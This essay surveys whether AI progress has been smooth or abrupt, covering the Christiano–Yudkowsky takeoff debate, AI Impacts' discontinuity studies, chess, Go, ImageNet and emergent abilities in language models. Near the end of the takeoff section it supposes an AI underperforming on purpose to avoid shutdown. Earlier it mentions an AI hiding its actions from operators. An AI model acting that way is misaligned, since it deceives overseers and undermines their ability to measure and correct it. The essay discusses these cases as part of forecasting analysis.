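# Has AI progress on individual tasks and benchmarks been smooth or discontinuous?

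## What counts as a discontinuity, and why the takeoff debate turns on it

Researchers measure progress in artificial intelligence by scoring systems on tasks such as winning at chess, labelling photographs, answering exam questions and writing software. The best score rises steadily over the years on some tasks, but on others a new system scores far above what anyone would have predicted by extending the earlier trend. People ask how often these jumps have happened mostly because they want to forecast future progress. Many of them expect AI to become far more capable than humans, and they disagree about how much warning the trend in scores will give. The passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it is called takeoff. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over whether takeoff would last decades or somewhere between a few hours and a few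 years. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) follows that dispute into the 2020s.

### Counting a jump in years

In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a research group's long-running study of the history of technology, a discontinuity is an abrupt advance far above what the past trend predicted. Its size is the number of years by which the advance came early:

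size = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly rate − years elapsed

Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new machine now reaches 800. At the old rate, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years, but they took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large. It reserves "robust" for a clear departure from a well-formed trend, because points are expected to miss a line drawn through scattered data.

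Because of the subtraction at the end, the formula gives zero if a field stands still for a century and then makes a century's worth of progress at once. Estimating the past rate takes the most judgement. In the method AI Impacts (2019) describes, researchers decide by eye whether a trend is linear or exponential and where it began, then take the average rate between the first and last points of that stretch. The choice of trend can greatly change the result. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, puts the steamship Great Eastern about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

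Measuring discontinuities in years of progress at the past rate also makes the test hard for AI to meet. Records for language models go back only a few years, and the field moves so fast that a system arriving eighteen months early could astonish its users and still fall far below the ten-year threshold.

### A jump or a steeper slope

Progress can also speed up permanently without any single large jump. If the measure in the earlier example, at 600 units, starts rising by 10 units a year instead of 2, each year brings five years' worth of progress at the old rate. That is four years more than expected, which is too little to count even as a moderate discontinuity. After twenty years, though, the measure stands at 800 instead of 640. Someone with only the two end points would calculate 200 ÷ 2 − 20 and report an 80-year jump, so sparse data can make a lasting increase in the rate of progress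 look like a sudden jump.

A sudden jump in a trend often comes with a change in its rate. According to AI Impacts, a superconductor discovered in 1987 beat the previous record temperature by 140 years' worth of progress, and the record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41 before. Grace suspects that in such cases the change in rate is more fundamental and the jump is just the start of it.

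Statisticians can try to separate the two. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fits several curves to the same data, including a straight line, a line with a single bend, and a pair of lines that allows both a sudden shift in level and a change of slope when "reasoning" models (which work through intermediate steps before they answer) appeared. But joelbkr warns in *Straight lines on graphs* that with only about twenty effective data points, nobody can reliably tell a break in a trend from a noisy continuation of it.

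### What goes on the axes

The obvious way to plot AI progress is against calendar time, which is how the public experiences it. AI researchers also plot performance against scale, meaning the size of a model and the amount of data and computation used to train it, or against the number of training steps as a single model learns. When training language models, developers track the loss, which measures the model's error in predicting text.

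A curve can be smooth on one of these axes and abrupt on another. If scores rise gently with scale and a company multiplies its spending a hundredfold in one go, scores will jump over calendar time. A skill may also arrive suddenly within a training run without causing a jump over calendar time, because last year's model already had it. Reports of "emergent abilities", which larger models have and smaller ones lack, concern scale, and do not by themselves show whether progress was abrupt over time. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who argued for the gradual side, ran into this problem in a written debate in September 2021. Christiano proposed measuring progress at the board game Go against either time or research spending. Yudkowsky pointed out that the spending curve might be smooth and the time curve sharp if the laboratory DeepMind had simply spent much more money.

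The vertical axis is just as open to choice. For games the usual measure is the Elo rating. By the standard formula, a player rated D points above an opponent scores on average 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, which is 50% with no difference, 64% at 100 points and 91% at 400. Elo ratings have no upper limit, but scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, do have one, and that limit alone bends the curve. Suppose a model's odds of answering a typical question correctly grow by a factor of 4.5 every year. Starting from 5%, its score rises to 19%, 52%, 83% and 96%. The middle years look like a breakthrough and the last like a plateau, though the odds improved at the same rate throughout.

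Chess shows how much reasonable measures of the same progress can differ. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) notes that each time a chess program's speed doubles, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially, its Elo rating linearly, and its search depth only logarithmically. By Grace's figures, a sixfold gain in speed adds about one level of search, and a doubling adds about 60 Elo points, according to chess forums. Ten doublings would therefore give a program about a thousand times as many positions, four more levels and perhaps 600 Elo points (fewer in practice, because the gains shrink among strong programs). The same program's progress would look explosive on a graph of positions and slow on a graph of depth.

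A discontinuity can also appear when steady progress on one measure meets a minimum requirement on another. Aeroplanes improved in speed and range year by year from 1903, but none could compete for the fastest Atlantic crossing until it could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The first to do so, in 1919, averaged about four times the speed of the record-holding liners. Grace calculates that the Wright brothers' first machine would have been only about six years ahead of the ships if it had had the range.

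### Christiano: a worse version comes first

Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds" argues that a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build, so somebody builds it first. If a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would change the world almost as much as the extremely powerful one, the world will already have changed a great deal when the extremely powerful one arrives.

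Christiano also expects investment to keep progress smooth. If some sum would buy an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier half that sum would have bought one able to transform the world, and the profits from those six months would have repaid the investor. Investors competing for such profits use up the easy gains. Christiano does expect jumps on problems that few people have tried to solve, and he told Yudkowsky that Go was such a case because a large laboratory took over a problem that individual programmers had been working on. He expected the industry to have spent trillions of dollars on research by the time AI nears human level, leaving no cheap way to leap ahead.

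He turned this into a prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output currently takes about 25 years to double. Doubling in four means growth of roughly 19% a year, so his "slow" takeoff is slow only compared with a fast one. According to Alexander, he still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. A continuous takeoff could also leave little time. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes, without a sudden jump, from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

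AI's record would support Christiano if scores moved gradually through the human range on crowded tasks, meaning those that many well-funded groups were working on, and if large jumps came only on neglected tasks or when spending rose sharply. As an example, he predicted in 2021 that coding assistants would go from poor to slightly less poor, and said that revenue from Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, might start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Repeated leaps from far below human performance to far above it on crowded tasks would count against him. One weakness of the test is that after any jump, a defender can say that the winning approach was neglected, even if the field was crowded. A claim that a field is crowded is therefore of little use unless someone makes it before the result.

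### Yudkowsky: smooth on which measure?

Yudkowsky accepts that precursors exist but denies that they tell you much. He told Christiano that, whatever happens, people will be able to look back and find earlier systems that led up to the final one and, with enough searching, a measure on which the whole path looks smooth. When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky returned to the subject a week later, Yudkowsky suspected that "stones", the unit of handicap used in a graph of Go progress, was a measure found this way. Christiano answered that he was using stones as a label for fixed Elo differences, and that the graph dated from before DeepMind's program AlphaGo.

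A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* raises the same objection using the atomic bomb. Early bombs look ordinary in explosive yield per dollar, but the commenter argues that nobody would have thought to plot that trend beforehand, and that the bombs' energy density, about a million times that of chemical explosives, shaped post-war strategy. The objection is serious for any survey that chooses its measures after the event, but weaker for measures that people were already using to direct their work. Grace accordingly trusts competitions and other assessments planned in advance over retrospective ones. The objection also applies to findings of discontinuity, since someone looking hard enough can find a jagged measure as easily as a smooth one.

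He next argued that having 95% of an invention's parts need not give you 95% of its impact, or even 10%. For example, no cryptocurrency with nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions appeared a year before it. Similarly, an AI that could hide 95% of its actions from its operators would have reason to behave, while one sure of hiding everything might not. Christiano replied that he had no strong view about the share of parts and was making a claim about what systems can do. If one system can improve itself explosively in a day, he argued, another could have done so in a month, years earlier, and would have gone first. He added that most new inventions start out weak, and that someone had to make the Wright brothers' aeroplane much better before it mattered.

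This rests on the idea that general intelligence may have a threshold. Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each neutron produces 0.999 successors on average, the population shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 over 10,000 generations, whereas at 1.001 it grows by about the same factor. A tiny, continuous change in the input therefore leads to a very different outcome. He also cites human evolution. Humans differ only slightly from chimpanzees biologically, yet the brain that evolved for making handaxes and outwitting rivals turned out to be good enough for nuclear engineering.

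Christiano thinks the analogy is weak because evolution was not selecting for technology or science, so it could leave large gains in those abilities unrealized, whereas AI companies constantly look for such gains. Yudkowsky grants that this difference should change the curve, but he still takes the human case as proof that, for some possible designs, a small change brings a wide range of abilities at once. In the second conversation, the researcher Ajeya Cotra identified what Christiano called probably the main disagreement, which is about how long an AI would need to improve itself explosively without human help. A weak system could never do it. Christiano expects that the first system able to do it would need a very long time, and that this time would then shrink year by year, while Yudkowsky expects it to be short from the start.

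A design change that lifts many unrelated abilities together would favour Yudkowsky's view, as would a break far above trend on a measure that everyone had accepted beforehand. He cited AlphaGo, the language model GPT-3 and the protein-structure program AlphaFold 2 as surprises of roughly this kind, though Christiano thought he overrated AlphaGo. A long run of smooth curves, correctly extrapolated in advance, would count against him, but only weakly, because a threshold that nobody has reached would not show up in the data. He also said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. Because his view allows for both outcomes, it is hard to refute, and a jump would give it only modest support.

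### AI Impacts: a low default

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* approaches the matter from the outside. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. Large jumps are rare across technologies, so the default chance of one near AGI is low, and the burden falls on arguments that AI is special. The group finds those arguments "uncompelling, but not decisively so". (It sets aside cases where a measure leaves zero for the first time. The first scooter of a given brand is an infinite jump in the number of such scooters, and nobody should care.)

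The group says what would change its mind about each argument. The argument from human evolution would be stronger if individual people, as opposed to groups sharing inventions through language, proved radically superior to apes at something evolution was selecting for. The idea that intelligence rests on one simple algorithm would need evidence that the algorithm is unusually simple compared with other inventions and that simple inventions tend to cause jumps. A threshold at human level would be more plausible if human abilities spanned a very narrow range on some dimension that matters everywhere.

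Payoff thresholds may make technical scores more prone to jumps than economic ones. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres a second, manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might then jump while value for money barely changed. AI Impacts acknowledges that this argument is theoretical. The main case in its favour is nuclear weapons, which brought a huge leap in explosive power per unit of weight but no obvious one in cost-effectiveness.

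AI's own record bears more on this position than on the other two. A single substantial discontinuity in recent AI, on a measure that people had already been trying to improve, would lead the group to raise its estimate. The increase would be larger than the change in the base rate alone, because the discontinuity would suggest that those who expect jumps had understood something. If there were no such jumps, AI would look like other technologies.

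### Where benchmark records run out

Self-improvement is the largest question in the takeoff debate that existing progress curves cannot settle. Christiano pictures AI output doubling in a year while humans do the research, then in six months, then in three, as AI takes over the research. AI Impacts replies that feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast and far enough to dominate, and would want a quantitative model showing why this one would. Scores can measure how well a system writes code or designs experiments, but not how much each improvement will speed up the next once the loop runs without people, because people did much of the work behind past progress.

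Benchmarks also don't measure economic impact. Yudkowsky expects regulation to keep capable AI out of housing, medicine and transport, so that world output stays near its trend until an AI powerful enough to ignore the rules appears. Cotra objected that large gains could come in computer hardware, software, manufacturing and logistics, which are less regulated. They could agree on every benchmark score and still disagree about this. The scores may also mislead. If a system came to expect that its developers would shut it down for showing a certain ability, it would have reason to underperform, and published scores would stay flat while the ability grew.

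## Long performance records: other technologies, chess, Go and image recognition

### How often other technologies jumped

AI Impacts bases its low default chance of a jump near AGI on a survey of other technologies. Between 2015 and 2020 its researchers collected inventions that might have caused a jump, such as the cotton gin and penicillin, and offered a bounty for suggestions. They looked for a measure with historical data for each invention and calculated how many years ahead of trend each new record came. They ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twenty of the trends had at least one discontinuity of more than ten years, and 15 had one of at least a century. Many of the jumps were in sparse or ragged data, though. Only ten events clearly departed from a well-formed trend and brought more than a century of progress at once. They include the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two telegraph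 cables across the Atlantic, and the atomic bomb, which was about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy per unit of weight.

The researchers picked these 38 trends because they expected to find jumps in them, so the share of technologies in general with jumps is probably lower than 20 out of 38. They call that figure a loose upper bound because they followed some trends for only a short stretch of history and may have missed jumps outside it. For forecasting, a rate is more useful than a share. The average trend had a clear century-sized jump about once every thousand years, or once every 70 or so new data points. In AI, where records fall several times a year, the rate per data point implies far more jumps than the rate per year, and the survey gives no reason to prefer either.

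The number of jumps also depends on the curve fitted to the data. Measured against a linear or exponential trend, the Royal Navy's largest ships made eleven jumps of 10 to 100 years in tonnage and six in displacement between 1637 and 1876. But their growth was closer to a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a particular date, and measured against a hyperbolic trend, none of the 17 jumps reaches ten years. However, extrapolating the hyperbola would have predicted infinitely large ships by about 1870.

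Jumps were much more common in the 16 trends that tracked only one desirable feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in the six that came closer to measuring what the product was for, such as the amount of cotton one person could gin in a day. The first group had 73 of the survey's 88 discontinuities, 32 of them equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. The second group had two, both smaller than a century. That count leaves out two early cotton gins that appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of the trend, but the researchers suspect that they are missing records of earlier machines. If AI followed the same pattern, scores on narrow skills would jump more often than measures of how much useful work a system does, but six trends are too few to rely on.

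### Algorithms before deep learning

Only two of the 38 trends measured AI, so Grace's 2013 study of algorithms is more relevant. It compiles records from six areas: satisfiability problems (a type of logic problem), chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, industrial optimization, and machine learning. Where the data allowed, Grace estimated how much of the improvement came from faster computers and credited the rest to better algorithms.

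Most of the gains were incremental. The largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year, and some optimization programs doubled in speed every year. Progress varied from year to year but was rarely zero. Algorithms contributed 50–100% as much as hardware, so hardware accounted for between half and two-thirds of the total gain. Computers were getting faster at a fairly predictable rate, so some of the smoothness may have come from hardware rather than from improvements in algorithms.

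Progress was much jumpier on individual problems than on average. In 1994 a leading program failed to solve one satisfiability problem in 3,000 seconds, and two years later a newer program solved it in a hundredth of a second. The researcher who published those times had chosen his examples to highlight fast progress, but they still show how a field can improve by a modest percentage each year while particular tasks go from impossible to trivial. Grace describes the whole study as a collection of first glances, and its machine-learning data are especially thin.

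### Chess

Chess has the best long record of any AI task. From 1984 to 2023, the Swedish Chess Computer Association ran programs against one another on standard hardware and published ratings based on thousands of games. The top program's Elo rating rose from 1631 at the end of 1984 to 2800 in 2004 and 3502 in 2018, a little over 50 points a year. Programs therefore took about twenty years to go from the level of an ordinary club player to that of the best humans. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no discontinuity in this record up to 2018 equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate.

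IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but this did not affect the Swedish rating list because Deep Blue was a purpose-built machine. The best program on the list that year was rated only 2418.

The one visible break came in 2008, when the top rating rose from 2935 to 3238. At the earlier rate of about 57 points a year, that 303-point gain would have taken a little over five years, so the record came about four years early. That year a program called Rybka 3 took the lead, and the association moved to computers with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores. Grace notes that the average program gained 120 points at the same time, which suggests that the new computers account for about that much of the rise. Without those 120 points, the record would have been about two years early. Rybka 3 must also have brought a real improvement, because rating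 lists that had kept their old hardware jumped too. The top rating then barely changed, standing at 3221 at the end of 2012 and 3241 a year later, slightly below the pre-2008 trend.

Neural networks were the next development that could have produced a jump in chess performance. Conventional programs judged positions with formulas that human experts had written and tuned. DeepMind's AlphaZero instead learned by playing against itself, and in December 2017 it played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional program. AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, according to *Truth from Zero* (2017). That score of 64% corresponds to an Elo difference of about 100 points, or two years of ordinary progress, and part of the difference may be due to the specialised Google chips on which AlphaZero ran. Stockfish's programmers made a similar gain in about two years without using a neural network,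 and they rated version 11 at 150 points above the version that had lost.

In August 2020 the Stockfish team added a neural network small enough to run on ordinary processors. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a gain of about 90 points in fast test games, and Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, reports a gain of about 130 for the whole release. A gain of 130 points is less than three years' progress at 50 points a year, though the team called it a "jump in strength". On the Swedish list, which used slower games, the top rating rose by 44 points in 2020, slightly less than in an average year.

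In the Stockfish team's own tests, the program gained about 80 points a year between 2016 and 2021. Stockfish 18 then gained up to 46 points over its predecessor, and Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, gained up to 44 more. But the top rating on the Swedish list rose by only 13 points between 2020 and the end of 2023, when the list closed.

Chess ratings may be too close to their upper limit for a large jump. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, argues that perfect play leads to a draw, so beyond a certain strength nobody can win the games needed to raise a rating further. Friedel's limit of about 4000 is a guess, but if it is roughly right, a perfect program would gain only about 350 points over the current Stockfish, which one list rates at about 3650. At 50 points a year, that is seven years of progress, too little to count as even a moderate discontinuity.

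### AlexNet and the ImageNet competition

The ImageNet competition, in which researchers build programs to identify what a photograph shows, began in 2010. The best entry that year mislabelled 28.2% of the images, and the best entry in 2011 mislabelled 25.8%. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet cut the figure to 16.4%, while every other team stayed above 25%. In an email that Grace quotes, the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun wrote that the whole field was stunned.

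AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures the jump on three scales. On the plain error rate, a fall from 50% to 49% counts the same as a fall from 2% to 1%, although the second is surely harder. The logarithm of the error rate shows how many times the error has halved. The reciprocal gives the average number of images a program labels per mistake. On each scale, the past rate of progress is the previous year's gain.

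| Scale | Gain, 2010–11 | Gain, 2011–12 | Years of progress | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, in percentage points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 3 |
| Halvings of the error rate | 0.13 | 0.65 | 5.1 | 4 |
| Images per mistake | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6.7 | 6 |

None of these reaches ten years, but all three depend on a "trend" consisting of one step between two competitions. Changing the 2011 winner's error rate by about one percentage point is enough to change whether AlexNet counts as a discontinuity. AlexNet would have been 14 years ahead in images per mistake if the 2011 winner had got 27% wrong instead of 25.8%, and only three years ahead if the 2011 winner had got 24.6% wrong.

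Measured by the plain error rate, no program could have made a ten-year jump in 2012. At 2.4 points a year, the rate would have taken 10.75 years to fall from 25.8% in 2011 to zero, so even a program that labelled every image correctly in 2012 would have been only 9.75 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts' result is therefore weak evidence that image recognition was progressing smoothly. It mostly shows that two years of data are too few to establish a ten-year jump or rule one out.

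According to LeCun's email, AlexNet's method, the convolutional network, was already well established. The new part was very efficient code for graphics processors, which let the team train a network in about a week on a single machine and spend eight months trying out improvements. So the sudden gain over calendar time came largely from using much more computation with an old method.

### Go

Go is the hardest of these records to interpret. AI Impacts' completed case studies do not include it, and nobody kept a rating list as thorough as the Swedish one for chess. In 2013, Grace combined several partial sources and found that programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. A stone is a unit of handicap. The weaker player starts with extra stones on the board, and one stone is worth about one amateur grade, or dan. Progress was uneven from year to year. In one series of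 matches against strong young players, the handicap that programs needed fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but at another point it did not change for three years.

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. One of the main disputes in the 2021 discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky was how far ahead of trend these wins put computer Go.

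Christiano first estimated that DeepMind's strongest Go system was about five years ahead of trend. The best programs of 2012 played at four to five dan, a strong amateur level. About four years later, the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones better, roughly matching a trend of one stone a year. Christiano attributed one of those stones to extra computing power during play. DeepMind's strongest system then gained about eight more stones, which by his count put it 7 to 10 stones ahead of trend. He subtracted three stones for computing power, which left a lead of about six years. He lowered this to five because he suspected that DeepMind's way of testing overstated the margin.

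Yudkowsky objected to using stones as a unit at the top of the scale. Professional grades are much closer together than amateur ones, and computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* counts each professional grade as a third of a stone. Yudkowsky asked whether professionals are equally close in Elo. If they are not, a large gain in winning chances could look like a small gain in stones. The figure of eight stones also surprised him, because he would not have been shocked to learn that even a perfect player would lose to Lee Sedol after giving him a nine-stone handicap. He also doubted that the programs of 2012 had played at five dan, except perhaps under favourable conditions such as fast games.

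Christiano counted each stone as a fixed 230 Elo points, a conversion he took from *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016). He then redid the calculation in Elo. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and the new system was about 3,200 points above the best of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in five years, or 11 years ahead of trend. He subtracted at least two years for hardware, and a further amount because games between versions of the same program exaggerate differences at the top, which left 7–9 years. His final best guess was 10 years, which he agreed was a lot more than 5, but he didn't explain why it was above his 7–9 range.

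Most of this revision comes from how much he subtracted from each count, and those allowances were rough guesses both times. The change of unit explains little of it, since 3,200 points is about 14 stones at 230 points to a stone, close to the 12 or 13 stones of his first count.

Christiano calls the system AlphaZero, but his figures describe AlphaGo Zero, a program that played only Go. The paper he cites, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues), is about AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero, which also plays chess and shogi, came out about two months later. The ratings also fit AlphaGo Zero. A DeepMind chart (2017) puts Crazy Stone, a strong earlier program, at about 1,900 and AlphaGo Zero at over 5,000, and *Truth from Zero* gives AlphaGo Zero's exact rating as 5,185.

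The same chart shows how the lead built up. The table below uses Christiano's starting point of 1,900 points in 2012 and his assumed rate of 200 points a year. It does not adjust for hardware.

| Version | Date | Elo (approximate) | Years ahead of the 2012 trend | Years ahead, measured from the previous version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,100 | 3 | 3 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,700 | 5 | 3 |
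| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,800 | 9–10 | 5 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 11 | 1 |

AI Impacts measures progress from one record to the next, and by that method none of these steps comes near ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The biggest step came after the match with Lee Sedol. If you treat the whole AlphaGo project as one advance, you get 11 years, just over the ten-year threshold for a discontinuity. Go programs improved far faster than before, making about ten years' worth of progress in the two years after Fan Hui's defeat. Whether to call that a discontinuity or a short, very steep slope depends on how finely you divide the project.

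Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argued soon after Fan Hui's defeat that AlphaGo should not be compared with the old trend. He said that small teams had produced that trend with little data and modest hardware, and that anyone could have expected faster progress once a large company took up the problem. The difference in hardware was large. computer-go.info lists an event in November 2014 that used laptops with two processor cores, whereas AlphaGo played Fan Hui on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics processors. Going from two processors to 1,202 takes about nine doublings. Grace reports a gain of roughly 100 Elo points per doubling, so the extra processors could add up to 900 points, or four and a half years of progress, though the true figure would be lower because each doubling adds less than the last.

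Brundage also pointed out that the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in 2011 and predicted superhuman Go within four years, only a year too early. But progress slowed after 2011, and Brundage accepted that a new forecast in 2015 would probably have given a later date. He was also writing before most of the lead existed, so his argument can account for the three years in the first row of the table more easily than for all eleven.

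Grace had already noted in 2013 that individuals, pairs and university groups wrote most Go programs, so Christiano's view that Go had been a neglected problem does not rest on hindsight. The contrast with chess is not clear-cut, since one man, Robert Houdart, wrote Houdini, the top-rated chess program of 2013. However, he could draw on strong open-source programs and decades of shared ideas.

DeepMind's results allow a better comparison, because it used much the same self-play method on both games. It ended up about ten years ahead of trend in Go and about two in chess. Christiano would expect this if chess programmers had already found most of the easy gains. The comparison is imperfect because frequent draws hold down rating differences in chess and because, as Yudkowsky points out, DeepMind was aiming for a simple, general chess program rather than the strongest possible one.

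## Experiments on model size and training: do abilities appear suddenly?

The records for chess, Go and image recognition track scores over calendar time, so they reflect both better ideas and bigger budgets. Researchers can partly separate the two in language models by training a family of models in the same way at several sizes and testing them all on the same tasks. Size here means the number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. Within a family, loss (a measure of prediction error) falls with size so regularly that developers use the trend to plan expensive training runs, but scores on particular tasks often change much less regularly.

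### The case for emergence

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, adding three-digit numbers.

| Parameters | Sums correct |
|---|---|
| Every model below 6 billion | under 1% |
| 13 billion | 8% |
| 175 billion | 80% |

Anyone extrapolating from the small models would have predicted that the largest would fail too. DeepMind's Gopher behaved similarly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, where guessing earns 25%. Every version below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the version with 280 billion scored 60%. The loss averages over all kinds of text, so it can fall smoothly while performance on one small part of that text changes abruptly. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict for one day than for a season.

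*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that were absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. One is telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size, and its developers suspected that its design was at fault. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design, later beat chance with 540 billion parameters. Some techniques also worked only in large models. For instance, asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering helped only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more.

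The size at which an ability appears varies between models. Three-digit addition appeared at 13 billion parameters in GPT-3 but at 68 billion in Google's LaMDA. A 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance on 14 tasks where the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 had not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data.

All these models are now obsolete, and the graphs have few points. GPT-3's largest version is 13 times the size of the next largest, so a steep but continuous climb between them would look like a jump. Wei and colleagues also found that on six of their tasks, the loss was already falling in small models whose scores had not improved.

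### The mirage argument

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the scoring method creates most of these jumps. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or fragments of words and numbers. Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters, N, grows:

loss = (N ÷ c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative

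The probability of getting one token right is then p = e^(−loss), which also rises smoothly. If an answer has L tokens and the grader accepts it only when all of them are right, the chance of success is about p^L. A grader who instead counts mistakes will find about L × (1 − p) wrong tokens per answer. For an answer of five tokens:

| Chance of getting each token right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
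|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1% | 3 |
| 0.6 | 8% | 2 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

Moving from 0.4 to 0.6 and then to 0.8 removes one mistake per answer at each step, but the first step adds 7 points to the exact score and the second adds 25.

The same reasoning makes GPT-3's improvement at addition look less sudden. If each answer has three digits and the model gets each digit right independently, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to getting 22%, 43% and 93% of digits right. That is still a large improvement, but it starts from 22% rather than 1%. The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, because one mistake in carrying can make several digits wrong.

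Small tests make the jump look sharper. If a model has a 0.3 chance of getting each token right, it will get a five-token answer fully right about once in 400 questions. On a test of 100 questions, it would score zero nearly four times out of five and look as if it could not do the task at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues first checked this by asking four versions of GPT-3 to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they counted only exact answers as correct, the ability to produce long answers appeared suddenly. They then scored the same outputs by the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct them, and performance improved steadily with size. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance on exact answers. However, the two largest versions differed in size by a factor of 26, so the smooth curve has too few points,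 as does the abrupt one.

They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from many contributors. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed there were scored by either exact match or whether the model picked the right multiple-choice option. That figure would be weaker evidence if BIG-Bench used those two methods for most of its tasks anyway. Their rescoring of LaMDA is more direct evidence. On multiple-choice tasks where LaMDA seemed to improve suddenly, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's stated probabilities are from the correct answer. They add that with so many combinations of task, scoring method and model family, some would show a jump by chance.

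Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported emergent abilities. One family of networks compressed and reconstructed photographs, and its average error fell smoothly with size. When they instead counted the photographs whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. This shows that a scoring method can create a jump, but not that it created every jump in language models. They explicitly leave open the possibility that language models have emergent abilities.

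### How much the replies change

Wei replies in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that only the right answer matters for tasks such as arithmetic. A sum with four digits out of five correct is useless to an accountant. This supports the view that usefulness can jump, and it fits AI Impacts' point about payoff thresholds. It doesn't rebut Schaeffer and colleagues' claim that underlying performance was improving steadily, so people could have seen the jump coming by measuring it.

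But people would have to know what to measure. The computer scientist Tianshi Li told Quanta that the mirage paper does not explain how to predict which scores will jump or when, so the abilities remain unpredictable in that sense. This resembles Yudkowsky's objection to smooth measures found after the fact. The objection is weak for arithmetic, where counting wrong digits is an obvious measure, but stronger for a task such as finding a flaw in software, where there is no agreed way to award partial credit.

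In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same data and tested them repeatedly during training on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and maths problems in English and in Chinese), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

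Du and colleagues rescored the two exams using the probability the model gave to the correct option, and the threshold remained. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but only to 0.75, the score for giving each of four options a 25% chance. The early gains may therefore reflect models becoming less confident in wrong answers without learning any of the right ones.

This is good evidence that changing the scoring method does not remove every threshold. But scores climbed gradually once the loss was below 2.2, so it is not evidence of a jump. Someone who had seen only the flat part of the curve would not have predicted the rise. The 2.2 threshold applies only to this training data and this way of dividing text into tokens, so other developers cannot use it as a warning level.

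Other thresholds come from a model's design. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial information-retrieval task that a model needs a minimum number of layers to solve at a given difficulty, whatever the scoring method.

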